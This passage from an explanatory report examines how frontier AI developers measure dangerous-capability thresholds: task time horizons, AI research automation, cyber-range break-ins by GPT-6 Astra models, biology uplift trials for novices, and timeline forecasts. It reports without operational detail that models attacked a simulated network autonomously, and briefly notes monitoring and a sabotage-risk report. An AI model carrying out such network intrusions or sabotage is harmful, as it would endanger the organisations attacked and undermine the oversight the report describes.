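| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 2 hours 20 minutes |
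| Writing inference code | 25% | 48 minutes |

The longest of these horizons is 16 times the shortest, a much larger gap than the 2.3-fold error in the threshold example. A flatter slope would widen the gap further. If a company's rule took effect at a four-hour horizon, the company could report that its agents had passed that threshold or were far below it, depending on which work it counted.

OpenAI reports that the overall success rate was 23% in March. At the same slope, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months corresponds to one doubling every four months, close to the pace of METR's chart. This is some evidence from ordinary work for the trend, but researchers choose which jobs to give an agent. They may avoid jobs they expect it to fail, which would raise the success rate, or hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

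In September OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 46% figure, because a limited number of multi-day successes can support a claim about what the system can do, while 46% is an average that includes all the failures.

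Neither figure is enough to determine whether OpenAI has reached its "High" threshold for AI research, which requires an effect equivalent to giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. An engineer who failed more than half of half-day tasks would be a poor assistant, but agents with the same failure rate might still have a large combined effect, because they can work on many tasks at once and a researcher can discard the failures.

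Some thresholds avoid the problem by measuring the pace of AI progress instead. Anthropic's policy also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold includes completing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) took a similar approach and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

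Such measures don't need human baseliners, but they detect acceleration only after it has begun. OpenAI calls its own measure a lagging indicator. A difficulty scale could give earlier warning, but only if someone had established which time horizon leads to acceleration.

### Cyber security

AISI's simulated attacks show how quickly a test rated in human hours can stop being useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. On the 32-step corporate network, the best run up to February 2026 completed steps that account for less than half of the time an expert would need for the whole attack, so there was still reason to doubt that models could finish it.

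On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well protected, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

This is strong evidence that the models can successfully attack networks like this one. It doesn't show how often an attack on a defended company would succeed, because AISI had turned the models' safeguards off, no defenders were fighting back, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also can't show where the models' limits lie, because they never failed it. A rating in expert hours would help people understand the achievement, but it wouldn't show those limits either.

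OpenAI had already given up its own "cannot" claim. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold. OpenAI based its first announcement on internal tests and expert assessments, and its threshold never required a comparison with human performance.

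OpenAI had to act before it knew whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, prompted partly by a separate security incident. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Part of this expense would have been unnecessary if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. Waiting for proof, however, would have left a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

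When tests could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the dangerous level, OpenAI began to apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead relied on judgement to conclude that Opus 4.6 was below that level. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its stronger models whether or not they reached the level.

### Biology

The same score can look reassuring or alarming depending on which group of people it is compared with. On the biology questions in the original pool for GPQA, specialists got 67% right and skilled people from other fields got 43%. A model that scored 55% would fall midway between the two groups. Its developer could truthfully call it "below expert level", while a critic concerned about novices could point out that it knows more than they do.

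Most of GPQA's outsiders had or were pursuing a doctorate in another science, which is more training than the undergraduate degree Anthropic gives as an example. People with less training would probably score lower, so using these outsiders as the novice baseline would understate how much a model could add to a novice's knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers skills closer to those that worry safety teams than GPQA's general science does, because its questions are about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, so a model had passed "expert level" on this test by early 2025, if that level is defined as the experts' average score.

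A model that answers questions better than an expert doesn't necessarily enable a novice to do an expert's laboratory work, which also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resemble part of the work of producing a virus. The core set was completed by 5.2% of the novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it.

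The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent in the laboratory, but weak evidence that AI gave them no help. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have more than doubled it. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 630 people, roughly four times as many as this trial had.

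No trial of this kind could test the strictest reading of OpenAI's threshold. If the concern is a model that enables one novice in 10,000 to succeed, researchers would have to recruit 30,000 people to expect three successes. Evaluators would need to study unusually talented or determined novices instead, or identify the step that stops most people and test whether AI removes it.

### Time horizons in forecasts

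Forecasters use the same yardstick to predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive. They choose a time horizon long enough for a capability such as automating AI research, then extend METR's trend to estimate when it will reach that length. METR's trend was the main input to the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues that this is a weak basis for a forecast. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essay also objects that METR's tasks all have checkable solutions, whereas inventing a better kind of AI may require ideas whose value nobody can check beforehand. It compares predicting such inventions from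 software tasks to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict when people would reach the Moon.

Defenders replied in the comments that the trend is an observed regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. They compared it to *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall as developers use more computing power. Lower error brings many useful abilities, though nobody has derived from first principles why it should. One commenter added that AI systems may have different limits from people, so a measure that can't account for what set Isaac Newton apart might still work for machines. A co-author pointed to the checks in METR's paper on whether the trend held for other kinds of tasks.

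The essay's author answered that those checks were narrow compared with the question of when AI will transform the world. Another participant took a middle position, arguing that the evidence slightly favoured the trend but showed almost nothing about how close AI was to abilities such as inventing new science.

METR's time horizon has continued to grow since then, faster than a simple extrapolation of the original trend, which supports the defenders on one point. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of about 6 hours in November 2026. The actual horizon was about 40 hours, so a safety plan based on the original trend would have been falsely reassuring.

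The forecast requires both predicting the horizon and knowing how long a horizon is enough. The table shows how much the forecast depends on that required length. Each entry gives how many months after November 2026 a 40-hour horizon would reach it.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 39 months |
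| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 32 months | 63 months |

A 2.3-fold error in the human times shifts the dates in the middle column by about four months. Choosing a year instead of a month as the required horizon shifts them by 13 months. Better baselines would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

One such requirement can already be given an early test. According to the essay, METR suggested that substantially automating AI research might take a horizon of tens of hours. Horizons have reached 40 hours on METR's tasks, yet OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, and the company describes people as still central to AI development. This doesn't refute the suggestion, because "substantially" is vague and OpenAI's agents may already be doing a large share of the routine work. But a forecast about OpenAI's everyday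 research that relies on horizons from METR's tasks needs evidence of how the two are related.
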